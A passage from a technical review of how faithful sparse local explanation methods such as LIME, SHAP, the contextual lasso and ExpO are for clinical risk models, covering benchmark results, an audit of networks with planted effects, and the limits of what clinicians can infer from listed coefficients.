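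The evidence on faithfulness is harder to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed each input from their own models by setting its coefficient to zero, and checked whether the drop in the predicted probability matched the input's relevance score. Setting a coefficient to zero removes exactly θᵢ(x)xᵢ from the score, so the test largely confirms that the model sums these terms. The input still enters the network that computes the other coefficients, so lactate could affect the prediction by changing the coefficient of age, even if its own coefficient is zero. Replacing the lactate value in the record and running the whole model again would detect this.

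### Separating context from the listed inputs

The missing term disappears if the coefficients do not depend on the inputs they multiply. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023), in *The Contextual Lasso*, achieve this by dividing the inputs into two groups. Context inputs z go into a neural network, which produces the coefficients. Explanatory inputs x appear only in the linear part:

log-odds = β₁(z)x₁ + … + β_p(z)x_p

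The formula also includes a constant, which depends on z too. If age and sex are context and lactate is explanatory, lactate's coefficient depends on a patient's age and sex but not on their lactate. With a coefficient of 0.4, raising lactate by one standard deviation adds exactly 0.4 to the log-odds, and raising it by three adds exactly 1.2. A coefficient of zero means that lactate has no effect on the prediction for anyone of that age and sex.

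Training chooses the network's weights to minimise the prediction error subject to a limit on the average size of the coefficients:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ · β(zᵢ), yᵢ), subject to (1/n) Σᵢ ‖β(zᵢ)‖₁ ≤ λ

The ordinary lasso is the special case in which β is the same for everyone. To enforce the limit, the last layer applies the lasso's shrinkage, moving every patient's coefficients toward zero by the same amount t and stopping at zero. Suppose the network first produces coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1 for one patient and 0.2 and 0.3 for another, and the average limit is 0.35. The layer then sets t to 0.1, and the coefficients become 0.4 and 0 for the first patient and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. Unlike a gradient penalty, this gives exact zeros, and their number can differ between patients. For new patients the model reuses the t from training, so one patient's coefficients can together exceed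 the limit.

Thompson and colleagues tested the method on energy use in a Belgian home and on the progression of Parkinson's disease. The context was the time and date for the home, and age and sex for the patients. Loss in the table is relative to a model that always makes the same prediction. LassoNet, one of the comparison methods, is a neural network that selects a single set of inputs for all cases.

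| Model | Energy use: loss / inputs used (of 25) | Parkinson's: loss / voice measures used (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 / 11.6 | 0.885 / 3.1 |
| Deep network | 0.433 / 25 | 0.367 / 16 |
| LassoNet | 0.423 / 25 | 0.263 / 15.5 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 / 2.8 | 0.113 / 1.6 |

The contextual lasso had the lowest loss and the shortest lists, but its lists leave out the context inputs. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the typical list for the home was empty, and the prediction came from the time and date alone. A clinician who saw an empty list for a patient could wrongly conclude that the model had used no inputs.

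The Parkinson's result may also be too optimistic. The 5,875 recordings came from only 42 patients, and Thompson and colleagues split the recordings at random, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data. Age and sex probably identify many of the 42 patients, so the network could have learned how advanced each person's disease was. The 2017 sepsis experiment avoided this problem by splitting the data by patient.

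A model built to give exact coefficients is more restricted. If urine output is not a context input, it cannot change the effect of lactate, and a single coefficient cannot represent danger at both low and high potassium. For the voice measures, Thompson and colleagues used curves instead of straight lines, which solves the potassium problem but replaces each coefficient with a plot. They say there is no definitive rule for dividing the inputs and recommend using knowledge of the field. An intensive-care model might need many context inputs to predict well, and the list of coefficients would not show the effect of changing any of them.

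### Selecting inputs for each patient, or for everyone

Some networks select inputs for each patient without separating out the context. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) presents one called LLSPIN, developed for small medical datasets. Its gating network uses the whole record to open or close a gate for each input, and a linear model then uses only the inputs with open gates. The linear model's coefficients are the same for everyone, so two patients' lists differ mainly in which inputs they include. One penalty limits the expected number of open gates, and another favors similar gates for similar patients.

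In a study of breast-cancer survival, LLSPIN used age and tumour size for 57.2% of patients and only a lymph-node measure for 1.2%. On a dataset of 62 colon samples with 2,000 inputs each, it classified 83.9% correctly using about seven inputs, while the lasso classified 81.5% correctly using 24. The accuracies varied by several percentage points between repetitions, so LLSPIN's advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but it used far fewer inputs.

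Yang and colleagues also tested faithfulness on handwritten digits. They removed pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's importance with the resulting loss of predictive performance. LLSPIN scored 0.95, while a random forest explained with SHAP values scored 0.53. Training LLSPIN to use similar gates for similar images made its explanations about three times as stable but lowered its faithfulness score slightly, to 0.93.

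*Neural Generators of Sparse Local Linear Models* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2020) presents NGSLL, which generates new coefficients for each case and keeps exactly K of them. With K = 1, it was 99.4% accurate on a two-class version of the digit task, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary deep network. Linear models with fixed coefficients were about 52% accurate when limited to one input.

This result is impressive for prediction, but it casts doubt on the explanation. One input with a fixed coefficient has almost no information about the class here, so most of the information must be in the choice of input and the size of its coefficient. Both come from a network that takes the whole image as input. A one-entry list is then similar to the single coefficient f(x)/x₁, which reproduces any score without showing where it came from.

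The same problem can arise with gates. A gating network could open the gate for one input whenever the rest of the record predicts death, and for a different input whenever it predicts survival. The prediction would then depend on which gate is open, and the value of the listed input could be almost irrelevant. Yang and colleagues suspect that TabNet, which also selects inputs for each case, does something like this, because it classified digits accurately while selecting blank pixels. High accuracy from a short list is therefore not enough evidence that the list is faithful. To test for this problem, one could change the inputs outside the list and rerun the gating network.

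LassoNet avoids this problem because an input it drops cannot affect any prediction. As Thompson and colleagues describe it, each input has a direct linear connection to the output, with an L1 penalty on its coefficient. If that coefficient reaches zero, the input's weights into the first hidden layer must also be zero. But the remaining inputs go through an ordinary neural network, so a local explanation still needs a gradient or a fitted model. On the energy data, the tuned LassoNet kept all 25 inputs, and forcing it to use about as few inputs as the contextual lasso made its predictions substantially worse.

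### Training a network so that fitted lists are accurate

ExpO, the method in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, combines the two approaches. It places no restrictions on the network's structure, but trains the network so that a linear model fitted later will be accurate. For each training case, the software samples m nearby points x′, runs the network on them and fits a linear model with coefficients β. It then adds the remaining error to the training loss:

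(1/m) Σ (f(x′) − β · x′)²

This penalty differs from a gradient penalty because it is zero for a steep straight line but positive for a U-shaped curve, even at the curve's lowest point, where the gradient is zero. The full version needs at least as many points as there are inputs. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen input at a time.

The next table compares networks trained with and without the full penalty. Fidelity error here is measured for LIME's linear models on points near each test case, without the factor of ¼. All outcomes are in standard deviations, and lower values are better.

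| Task | Prediction error without / with ExpO | Fidelity error without / with ExpO |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.140 / 0.057 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.041 / 0.011 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.033 / 0.0025 |
| Release year of songs | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.117 / 0.029 |

Fidelity error fell by more than half in each task, with little change in prediction error. ExpO also improved the fidelity and stability measures by at least 50% in a network that predicted deaths in hospital from 51 inputs, without affecting accuracy. The version that needs less computation improved them by at least 25% but slightly reduced accuracy. According to the same paper, ordinary L1 and L2 penalties did not affect these measures, which is evidence against the idea that a weight penalty would make LIME's lists more accurate.

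ExpO does not penalise long lists, but the lists can still become shorter. For one house, the fidelity error fell from 1.15 to 0.02, and the number of coefficients that did not round to zero fell from 11 to 7. The fidelity tests used points with a spread of only 0.1 standard deviations around each case, so they do not show whether the lists stay accurate for a change of a full standard deviation.

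A user study came closer to testing realistic changes. Online participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target range by changing one unnamed feature at a time, and saw a new explanation after each change. After excluding six people who took an extreme number of steps in at least one round, the study found that the remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary network and 15 had no preference.

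This is good evidence that better fidelity helps people predict what a model will do when an input changes, but it leaves open whether the lists show what a prediction depends on. A doctor who can't freely change a patient's inputs also has a different task. The paper also compares ExpO with self-explaining networks. When the two were about equally accurate, the ExpO network scored much better on the fidelity and stability measures.

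### What each method guarantees

The guarantees below concern the model's behaviour, on the scale where the list adds up. For a risk model, this is normally the log-odds.

| Method | Does the list add up to the patient's score? | Do the coefficients give the effect of changing an input? | Is the list short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Not necessarily | Only on average, over the chosen neighbourhood | At most k inputs |
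| S-LIME | Not necessarily | As for LIME, but repeat runs usually select the same inputs | At most k inputs |
| Anchored lists (Koriche and colleagues) | Yes | No, but low fidelity error guarantees low relevance error | At most k coefficients |
| Self-explaining network | Yes | Approximately, if the penalty is small near the patient | Only if it uses a few concepts |
| Contextual lasso | Yes, including the constant | Exactly for explanatory inputs while the context is fixed; not for context inputs | Usually, but with no fixed maximum |
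| LLSPIN | Yes | Only while the gates stay the same | Usually, but with no fixed maximum |
| NGSLL | Yes | No, because the coefficients can change with the inputs | Exactly K inputs |
| LassoNet | It gives no list of local coefficients | Only for dropped inputs, whose effect is zero for everyone | Depends on the penalty |
| ExpO with LIME | Not necessarily | More accurately than without ExpO in tests, but with no guarantee for a given patient | At most k inputs, through LIME |

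## How faithful are explanations of clinical risk models when tested?

Several studies in 2026 tested explanations of models that predict outcomes from patient data, though none set out to test networks trained with sparsity penalties. Their results for LIME are the most relevant to sparse linear explanations, because LIME fits a linear model near one patient and can limit how many inputs that model uses. The studies also cover SHAP and integrated gradients, which score each input by its contribution relative to a reference. The results for these two methods are only indirect evidence, because the scores are not slopes and neither method limits how many inputs an explanation includes.

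### Nine networks trained on hospital records

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues published a benchmark based on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used in the 2017 sepsis experiment. Its three tasks were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task, they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) and a transformer, giving nine model-task pairs.

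They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen records with six methods and a random ranking, and scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

For example, a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.05 give a score of 0.285. The table shows the number of pairs in which each method scored higher than the random ranking and higher than integrated gradients.

| Method | How it scores inputs | Beat random | Beat integrated gradients |
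|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Attention weights combined with their gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged along a path from a reference | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimated share of the prediction | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | Gradients adjusted for attention layers | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from a reference, passed back layer by layer | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
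| LIME | Fitted linear model | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The Chefer method needs attention layers, so it applies to only six pairs.

LIME lost to the random ranking in three of the nine pairs and to integrated gradients in all nine. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, LIME would beat the random ranking in at least six pairs about a quarter of the time, while integrated gradients would beat LIME in all nine only once in 512 attempts. The pairs are not independent because they share patients, but the contrast is still large.

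LIME may have done badly partly because Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 altered copies per record, whereas Zhou and colleagues used up to 100,000 to get repeatable lists for hourly sepsis data. Fan and colleagues advise against LIME and SHAP for such networks, partly because explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. But a doctor could easily wait for one patient's explanation, which would take about 2 seconds with LIME and 8 with SHAP.

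The six methods did not include plain input gradients. The closest result comes from GIM, which ranked first only on a network without attention. On that network, GIM practically reduces to multiplying each gradient by its input. A list based on gradients can therefore do well, but one result is weak evidence.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of reference

Integrated gradients scores each input by multiplying its change from a reference record to the patient's record by its average gradient along the path between them. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the two records.

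Averaging the gradient between a reference input and the actual input can make up for the zero gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Between a reference of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the whole output. But with a reference of 1.5, the score is 0 because the gradient is 0 all the way to x = 2.

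The choice of reference can therefore hide the abnormality a doctor is looking for. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give an example from pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where disease can show up as an absence of normal pressure. An all-zero reference matches the diseased part of the recording, so that part gets a score near zero. They instead use a generated healthy version of the same patient's image as the reference, and report more faithful explanations on three medical image datasets.

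Hospital records raise a similar problem. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* describes two references for comparing a laboratory measurement. An empty reference gives the measurement credit for having been taken at all, while the typical value for that test gives it credit only for being unusual. The study used typical values because they gave more faithful results.

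### Why SHAP's perfect score was guaranteed

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, July 2026) compared LIME and SHAP explanations of a random forest on four public healthcare datasets. Score fidelity is 1 minus the average gap between the model's probability and the one implied by the explanation. Decision fidelity is the share of cases in which the model and the explanation give the same class. The last two columns give the number of inputs, counted by the same one-tenth rule as the effective number of features.

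| Task | Forest's accuracy | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity | Inputs in LIME list | Inputs in SHAP list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean birth | 98.5% | 0.890 | 0.932 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 67.9% | 0.832 | 0.538 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Breast cancer | 97.1% | 0.883 | 0.983 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 99.4% | 0.791 | 0.917 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

For diabetic retinopathy, LIME's fitted model agreed with the forest's decision only slightly more than half the time. Its score fidelity was better than for early-stage diabetes, so the forest's probabilities for retinopathy were probably closer to 50%. If the forest gives a patient a probability of 58% and LIME's model gives 42%, the probabilities differ by only 16 percentage points but lead to opposite decisions.

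SHAP had a score fidelity of 1.000 on every dataset, and this follows from how it works. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% and a patient's is 30%, and the model uses only lactate and age. Revealing the patient's lactate first raises the expected risk from 10% to 22%, and revealing age then raises it to 30%. In the other order, age raises it to 14% and lactate raises it to 30%. SHAP averages over the orders:

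- lactate: (12 + 16) / 2 = 14 percentage points
- age: (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 percentage points

The steps add up to 20 points in either order, so the averages do too. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so Kernel SHAP estimates the averages from samples. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, computes them exactly. Adding the scores to the average risk then reproduces the forest's output, so score fidelity is always 1.

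A list that gave all 20 points to age and none to lactate would also score 1.000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that any method whose scores must add up to the output passes this kind of test trivially, and Qureshi and colleagues also warn against reading the result as a win for SHAP. Günther and colleagues prove that exact SHAP values for one patient do not narrow down how the model could classify a random sample of other patients if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. The values do narrow this down if the depth is limited.

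LIME's fidelity scores compare its linear model with the forest only at the patient's own record, so they do not show whether its coefficients correctly describe the effects of small changes to that record. LIME and SHAP ranked their top inputs in almost unrelated orders on retinopathy (average rank correlation 0.08), but agreed more on early-stage diabetes (0.66). These figures may not apply to neural networks, because the forest is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

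### How well LIME's line fits around the patient

Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations fit the model around each patient in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*. Their model uses 207 rules extracted from an ensemble of neural networks to predict arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. They explained its predictions for 3,670 patients, each described by 79 attributes.

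LIME's linear models explained 56% of the weighted variation in the risk model's output on altered copies of a patient's record. On the original record, their estimates differed from the risk model's predicted probability by a mean of 0.187 and a median of 0.120. Umbrico and colleagues attribute the poor fit to jumps in the output where one rule stops applying and another starts.

The lists were also less specific to individual patients than local explanations are meant to be. For more than 99% of patients, LIME's top five included the same four attributes: body mass index, the number of lymph nodes removed, and two indicators of missing information, one for radiotherapy technique and one for diabetes. SHAP's top five varied more between patients, but they also depended on which 30 patients served as the reference group. When the group changed, two top-ten lists shared on average only 43%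 of their combined attributes.

For the removal test, Umbrico and colleagues replaced up to ten top-ranked attributes with values from other real patients and averaged the drop in the predicted probability. They also changed one attribute at a time and correlated the effects with each method's scores. One comparison method counts how often an attribute occurs in the rules that apply to the patient.

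| Ranking | Average drop after replacing top attributes | Correlation with single-attribute effects |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 0.336 |
| Rule counts | 0.299 | 0.169 |
| LIME | 0.225 | 0.251 |
| Random | 0.039 | – |

LIME clearly beat the random ranking here. It also did better than rule counts at predicting the effect of changing one attribute, but worse when several changed together. Such conflicts are common. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that measures such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity give conflicting results. A claim that one method is more faithful than another should therefore specify the measure used.

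### How small the effects can be

Fan and colleagues count wins, which doesn't show how large the differences are. The November 2026 study *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* reports their sizes for five networks, averaged over three tasks and two intensive-care databases. The researchers replaced several different amounts of the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest value in time for the same test, and averaged the resulting changes in the prediction.

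| Ranking | Average change, range over the five networks |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.031–0.067 |
| TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences | 0.009–0.029 |
| Random | 0.002–0.007 |

Integrated gradients beat the random ranking on every network by a factor of 5 to 30, but even its best result was an average change in predicted probability of less than 7 percentage points. TimeSHAP's results were between 1 and 3 points. A reader who sees a measurement at the top of one of these rankings might expect the prediction to depend on it much more.

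The small numbers do not necessarily mean that the rankings are poor. A potassium reading is often almost the same as one taken an hour earlier, so replacing one with the other changes little. The results of removal tests also depend on what replaces the removed value. The following results are for a transformer that sorts each measured value into a range.

| Ranking | Measurement deleted | Replaced by the median | Replaced by the nearest value in time |
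|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Attention weights | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |

Deleting measurements made attention look far more faithful than integrated gradients, while both kinds of replacement put integrated gradients slightly ahead.

The next table separates the evidence on fitted linear lists from the evidence on related methods.

| Study | Model explained | Direct evidence on local linear explanations | Related methods only |
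|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Neural networks on hospital records | LIME | Integrated gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT, GIM, Chefer |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Random forest | LIME, with about ten inputs at most | SHAP |
| Umbrico and colleagues | Rules extracted from neural networks | LIME, ranked over all 79 attributes | SHAP, rule counts |
| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* | Neural networks on intensive-care records | None | Integrated gradients, TimeSHAP, attention |
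| Geiger and colleagues | Neural networks on medical images | None | Integrated gradients |

Only the lists in the random forest study are known to be both short and linear. The direct evidence is unfavourable to LIME on the whole, but it does not show how faithful a list would be to a network trained to be easy to approximate, as ExpO's networks are.

### Auditing networks with planted effects

Nobody fully knows what a network trained on real patient data has learned. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, avoided this problem by simulating patients who had a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm and planting known effects in the data. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month, then asked language models to work out what the networks did. Their study tested auditing by language models, not sparse linear explanations, but one of the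 failures involved a local linear approximation.

With the weights in its prompt and no tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted effect in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but it was unreliable at 3,457 weights. In the failed runs, it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, so it computed and reported the gradient at one central point. That gradient was correct, but it was a poor description of the whole network and implied effects that did not exist.

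One of the planted effects shows how this can happen. Two laboratory values, l₅ and l₈, ran from 0 to 10, and the log-odds of death included

1.6 · σ(l₅) · σ(l₈), with σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(l − 5)))

Here σ rises from near 0 to near 1 around a value of 5, so risk goes up only if both values are high. At the central point, where both are 5, the slope for l₅ is 0.4 per unit. Extending that slope predicts that a rise in l₅ from 2 to 8 adds 2.4 to the log-odds. For a network that had learned the formula exactly, the true effect would depend on l₈:

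| l₈ | True effect of raising l₅ from 2 to 8 | Prediction from the central slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 2.4 |

With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the planted effect in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted effect. It did equally well when the tool returned only the network's predictions. A hospital could therefore commission such an audit without the vendor sharing the model's weights.

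Liu and Yang also trained a network on faulty labels. To imitate deaths that go unrecorded because families take dying patients home, they lowered the recorded log-odds of death by 3.0 for women farmers over 65, about 4% of patients. The trained network's log-odds for this subgroup were 1.60 too low. Astra found the subgroup in all six runs with the tool, three of them without access to the weights. It fitted an additive model to the network's predictions for a made-up population and looked for groups that the additive model got wrong.

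A short script that searched combinations of conditions also found the subgroup, in under a second, but wrongly placed the age limit at 70. Two of the three comparison models made the same mistake and the third missed the subgroup, so the script did as well as any of them. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kind of subgroup to search for when they wrote it. Another script, based on a decision tree, found nothing.

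These audits faithfully described the networks, including the networks' flaws. Even in networks without a planted effect, Astra listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run, which were real but small quirks of the trained network. The networks were small and the data simulated, so the success rates may not carry over to models in use.

### What one patient's list would have shown

If a 70-year-old woman farmer's risk of death should be 40% but the network's log-odds are 1.60 too low, the network gives her a risk of 12%. As a simplification, we can assume that the network is otherwise additive and that the shift of 1.60 applies fully inside the subgroup and not at all outside it. A list that reports the effect of changing one input at a time would then show the shift for some patients but not others.

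| Patient | Changes that reveal the shift |
|---|---|
| Woman farmer, 70 | Sex, occupation, or age lowered to 50 |
| Man, farmer, 70 | Sex |
| Woman, not a farmer, 70 | Occupation |
| Man, not a farmer, 50 | None |

The first patient's list would have an extra −1.60 for being a woman, for being a farmer and for being 70 instead of 50. These add up to −4.80, three times the actual shift, because changing any one of the three conditions removes the whole shift. SHAP, with the man in the last row as its reference, would give each condition −0.53, which adds up correctly. Both lists would suggest that being a woman and working on a farm lower the risk, without showing that this holds only in combination and only after 65. If the network's output changes steeply at 65 and is flat on either side, a list of gradients would show even less, because the age coefficient at 70 would not include the shift.

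For most other patients, the list would reveal nothing about the subgroup. An auditor would have to read the lists of 17 randomly chosen patients to have an even chance of including a woman farmer over 65. The results of Günther and colleagues imply that even a perfect list for someone else cannot rule out such a subgroup unless the model is known to be simple.

The missing information is not hard to get by changing inputs in combination. The network had 11 inputs. With one alternative value for each, a patient's record has 232 versions that differ in at most three inputs, including the unchanged record. Running the network on all 232 versions of any one patient's record, even that of the man in the last row, would reveal the shift, provided that the alternative values cross the age limit.

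## What can clinicians conclude from such an explanation, and what do they do with it?

Suppose an explanation passes every test of faithfulness and gives lactate a coefficient of 0.4 for a patient whose predicted risk of death is 30%. A doctor can conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient's recorded lactate were slightly higher. But deciding what to do for the patient takes knowledge that the explanation does not contain. In studies, explanations often make clinicians more willing to accept a prediction, but there is much less evidence that they help clinicians notice when a prediction is wrong.

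### A coefficient is not a treatment effect

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known warning. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The networks might have learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read, so the researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression.

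A faithful coefficient can still mislead clinicians, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 8% of patients with asthma die with the intensive care they usually get, 20% would die with ordinary care, and 11% of patients without asthma die. A model trained on these outcomes gives asthma a coefficient of −0.35 in log-odds. The coefficient is correct for predicting deaths among patients who get the usual treatment. But a hospital that relied on it to keep patients with asthma out of intensive care would raise their risk of death from 8% to 20%.

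No test of faithfulness would catch the problem, because the coefficient describes the model correctly. More records from the same hospitals would not remove the problem.

Even when doctors can change an input, its coefficient doesn't show whether changing it would help the patient. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood without treating whatever had raised it would lower the predicted risk but might do nothing for the patient. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, note that AI models typically rely on correlations, while people tend to think in terms of cause and effect. Clinicians may therefore mistake the coefficients for causal effects. Estimating the effect of a treatment takes a randomised trial, or a study that separates the treatment's effect from the reasons doctors had for giving it.

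*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows how reading an explanation causally could harm a patient. The network in the paper predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. One explanation gave a very high score to the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving. Another listed changes that would take the prediction out of the top 5% of risk: a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. Turning down the oxygen would lower the predicted risk but could seriously harm the patient.

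### When two measurements carry the same information

Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose they always move together in the training data, and a patient's log-odds of death rise by 0.6 when both increase by one standard deviation. Many pairs of coefficients fit these data equally well. The table assumes a 30% risk of death for a patient with average values of both.

| Creatinine coefficient | Urea coefficient | Sum of absolute values | Risk if both are 1 above average | Risk if only urea is high, 2 above average |
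|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 44% | 44% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 44% | 59% |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 44% | 16% |

An L1 penalty on the coefficients helps avoid the last row, where high urea seems to protect the patient, because the penalty is larger for that row than for the others. But the penalty is the same for the first three rows, so chance may decide which one training produces. In real data the two measurements differ slightly, and the penalized model may then keep whichever happens to predict a little better in that sample.

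A doctor who sees creatinine on the list and not urea should therefore read the entry as "kidney function". Urea may still be relevant to the patient, and another model trained on the same records may use it. Whether a model uses creatinine or urea does matter for unusual patients. Stomach bleeding can raise urea while creatinine stays normal, and the first three models would then give the same patient risks of 30%, 44% and 59%.

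### Missing tests and treated patients

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the absence of a result is informative. Modelers often replace a missing lactate value with the average and add a yes-or-no input for whether anyone measured it. Suppose this added input has a coefficient of 0.5, and a patient without a lactate test has a predicted risk of 30%. If a doctor orders the test and the result is exactly average, the predicted risk rises to 41%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

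The model's response may have been correct, because doctors in the training data ordered the test when a patient worried them. But if the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone, the input no longer reflects a doctor's concern, and the predictions become too high. Such inputs can be prominent in explanations, as they were in LIME's lists for the lymphoedema model.

If a model has no indicator for missing values, its explanation may list a lactate coefficient of 0.4 for a patient whose lactate nobody has measured. The coefficient then describes how the model responds to lactate values near the filled-in average. This can also mislead readers unless they know that the measurement was missing.

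Treatment also changes the measurements. A patient may have normal blood pressure only because of a drug that raises it. If the model's inputs do not include the drug, the model treats this patient like someone with healthy circulation. A faithful explanation would then show that blood pressure does not add to the predicted risk, even though needing the drug is a sign of severe illness.

### What a short list leaves out

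In the gradient-penalised sepsis network, an average of 27 of the 47 inputs had gradients too small to count as effective features. If the largest coefficient is 0.4, for lactate, an input with a coefficient of 0.03 belongs to this group. If all 27 have coefficients of that size and a patient is one standard deviation on the harmful side for each, together they add 0.81 to the log-odds, compared with 0.4 for one standard deviation of lactate. A display could report the combined contribution of the omitted inputs.

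Other important facts never enter the model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed LIME explanations to 16 people who care for patients with HIV, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The model predicted whether treatment would fail to control the virus. Participants used familiar laboratory markers to make sense of the predictions, but they said that patients' social circumstances were central to how they assessed risk themselves. If the record has no field for housing problems or a lost job, an explanation can't list them, and a faithful one should not imply that the model considered them.

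### A sensible list can accompany a wrong prediction

A list of coefficients omits the model's constant, so clinicians cannot tell from it whether all the predicted risks are too high. Training on balanced classes can multiply a predicted risk several times without changing any log-odds coefficient. The list also does not show whether the patient's record is correct. If a laboratory mixes up two samples and reports a lactate of 8 for a healthy patient, lactate will reasonably appear in the explanation as the reason for a high predicted risk.

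Even a model with correct coefficients and inputs gives only a probability. If the model is well calibrated, about seven in ten patients with a predicted 30% risk of death survive, and clinicians cannot tell from the listed features which patients those will be.

Clinicians nevertheless tend to approve of lists that match their expectations. In the interviews with cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), many participants felt that SHAP explanations agreed with their clinical experience. One said they would also have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be the most relevant input. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but the same marker could top the list for a patient whose prediction is badly wrong.

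In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians rated the SHAP rankings highly for fitting clinical experience. The paper does not treat their approval as evidence of clinical benefit, and it warns that the rankings are specific to the model and may change with the sample of patients.

### How explanations change trust and acceptance

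Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine. The predictions came from a recurrent network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions with 55 inputs. Each participant went through five cases:

1. They learned that the model had rated the patient as high risk, and saw a table of the patient's measurements.
2. They ranked the five measurements that they thought best indicated the risk.
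3. They saw an integrated-gradients explanation, a counterfactual (changes to the record that would lower the prediction below the high-risk threshold) and a rule (conditions that are enough to keep it above the threshold), in random order.
4. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated how far they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust and understanding, from −2 to 2.

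| Explanation | Increased trust in the prediction | Increased understanding of the model | Average number of inputs re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients did best on all three measures, though the ratings were modest and participants re-ranked fewer than one input per explanation on average. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred to see only the top few inputs, which supports the idea that clinicians want short lists. The result is only indirect evidence about lists of coefficients.

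The study does not show whether the extra trust was justified. All five patients were high risk, and a clinician had checked that they looked high risk, so participants never saw a prediction that they should have rejected. The table of measurements included only the 13 inputs that appeared in at least one explanation, so participants could not notice if an explanation had missed something important among the other 42. Brown and colleagues suggest that changing clinicians' rankings can improve their decisions, but they did not measure treatment decisions.

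A study by Hur and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, came closer to measuring behaviour. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to order before operations, then saw the advice of an AI system and could revise their decisions. The advice came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation in words. The study measured acceptance as

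weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

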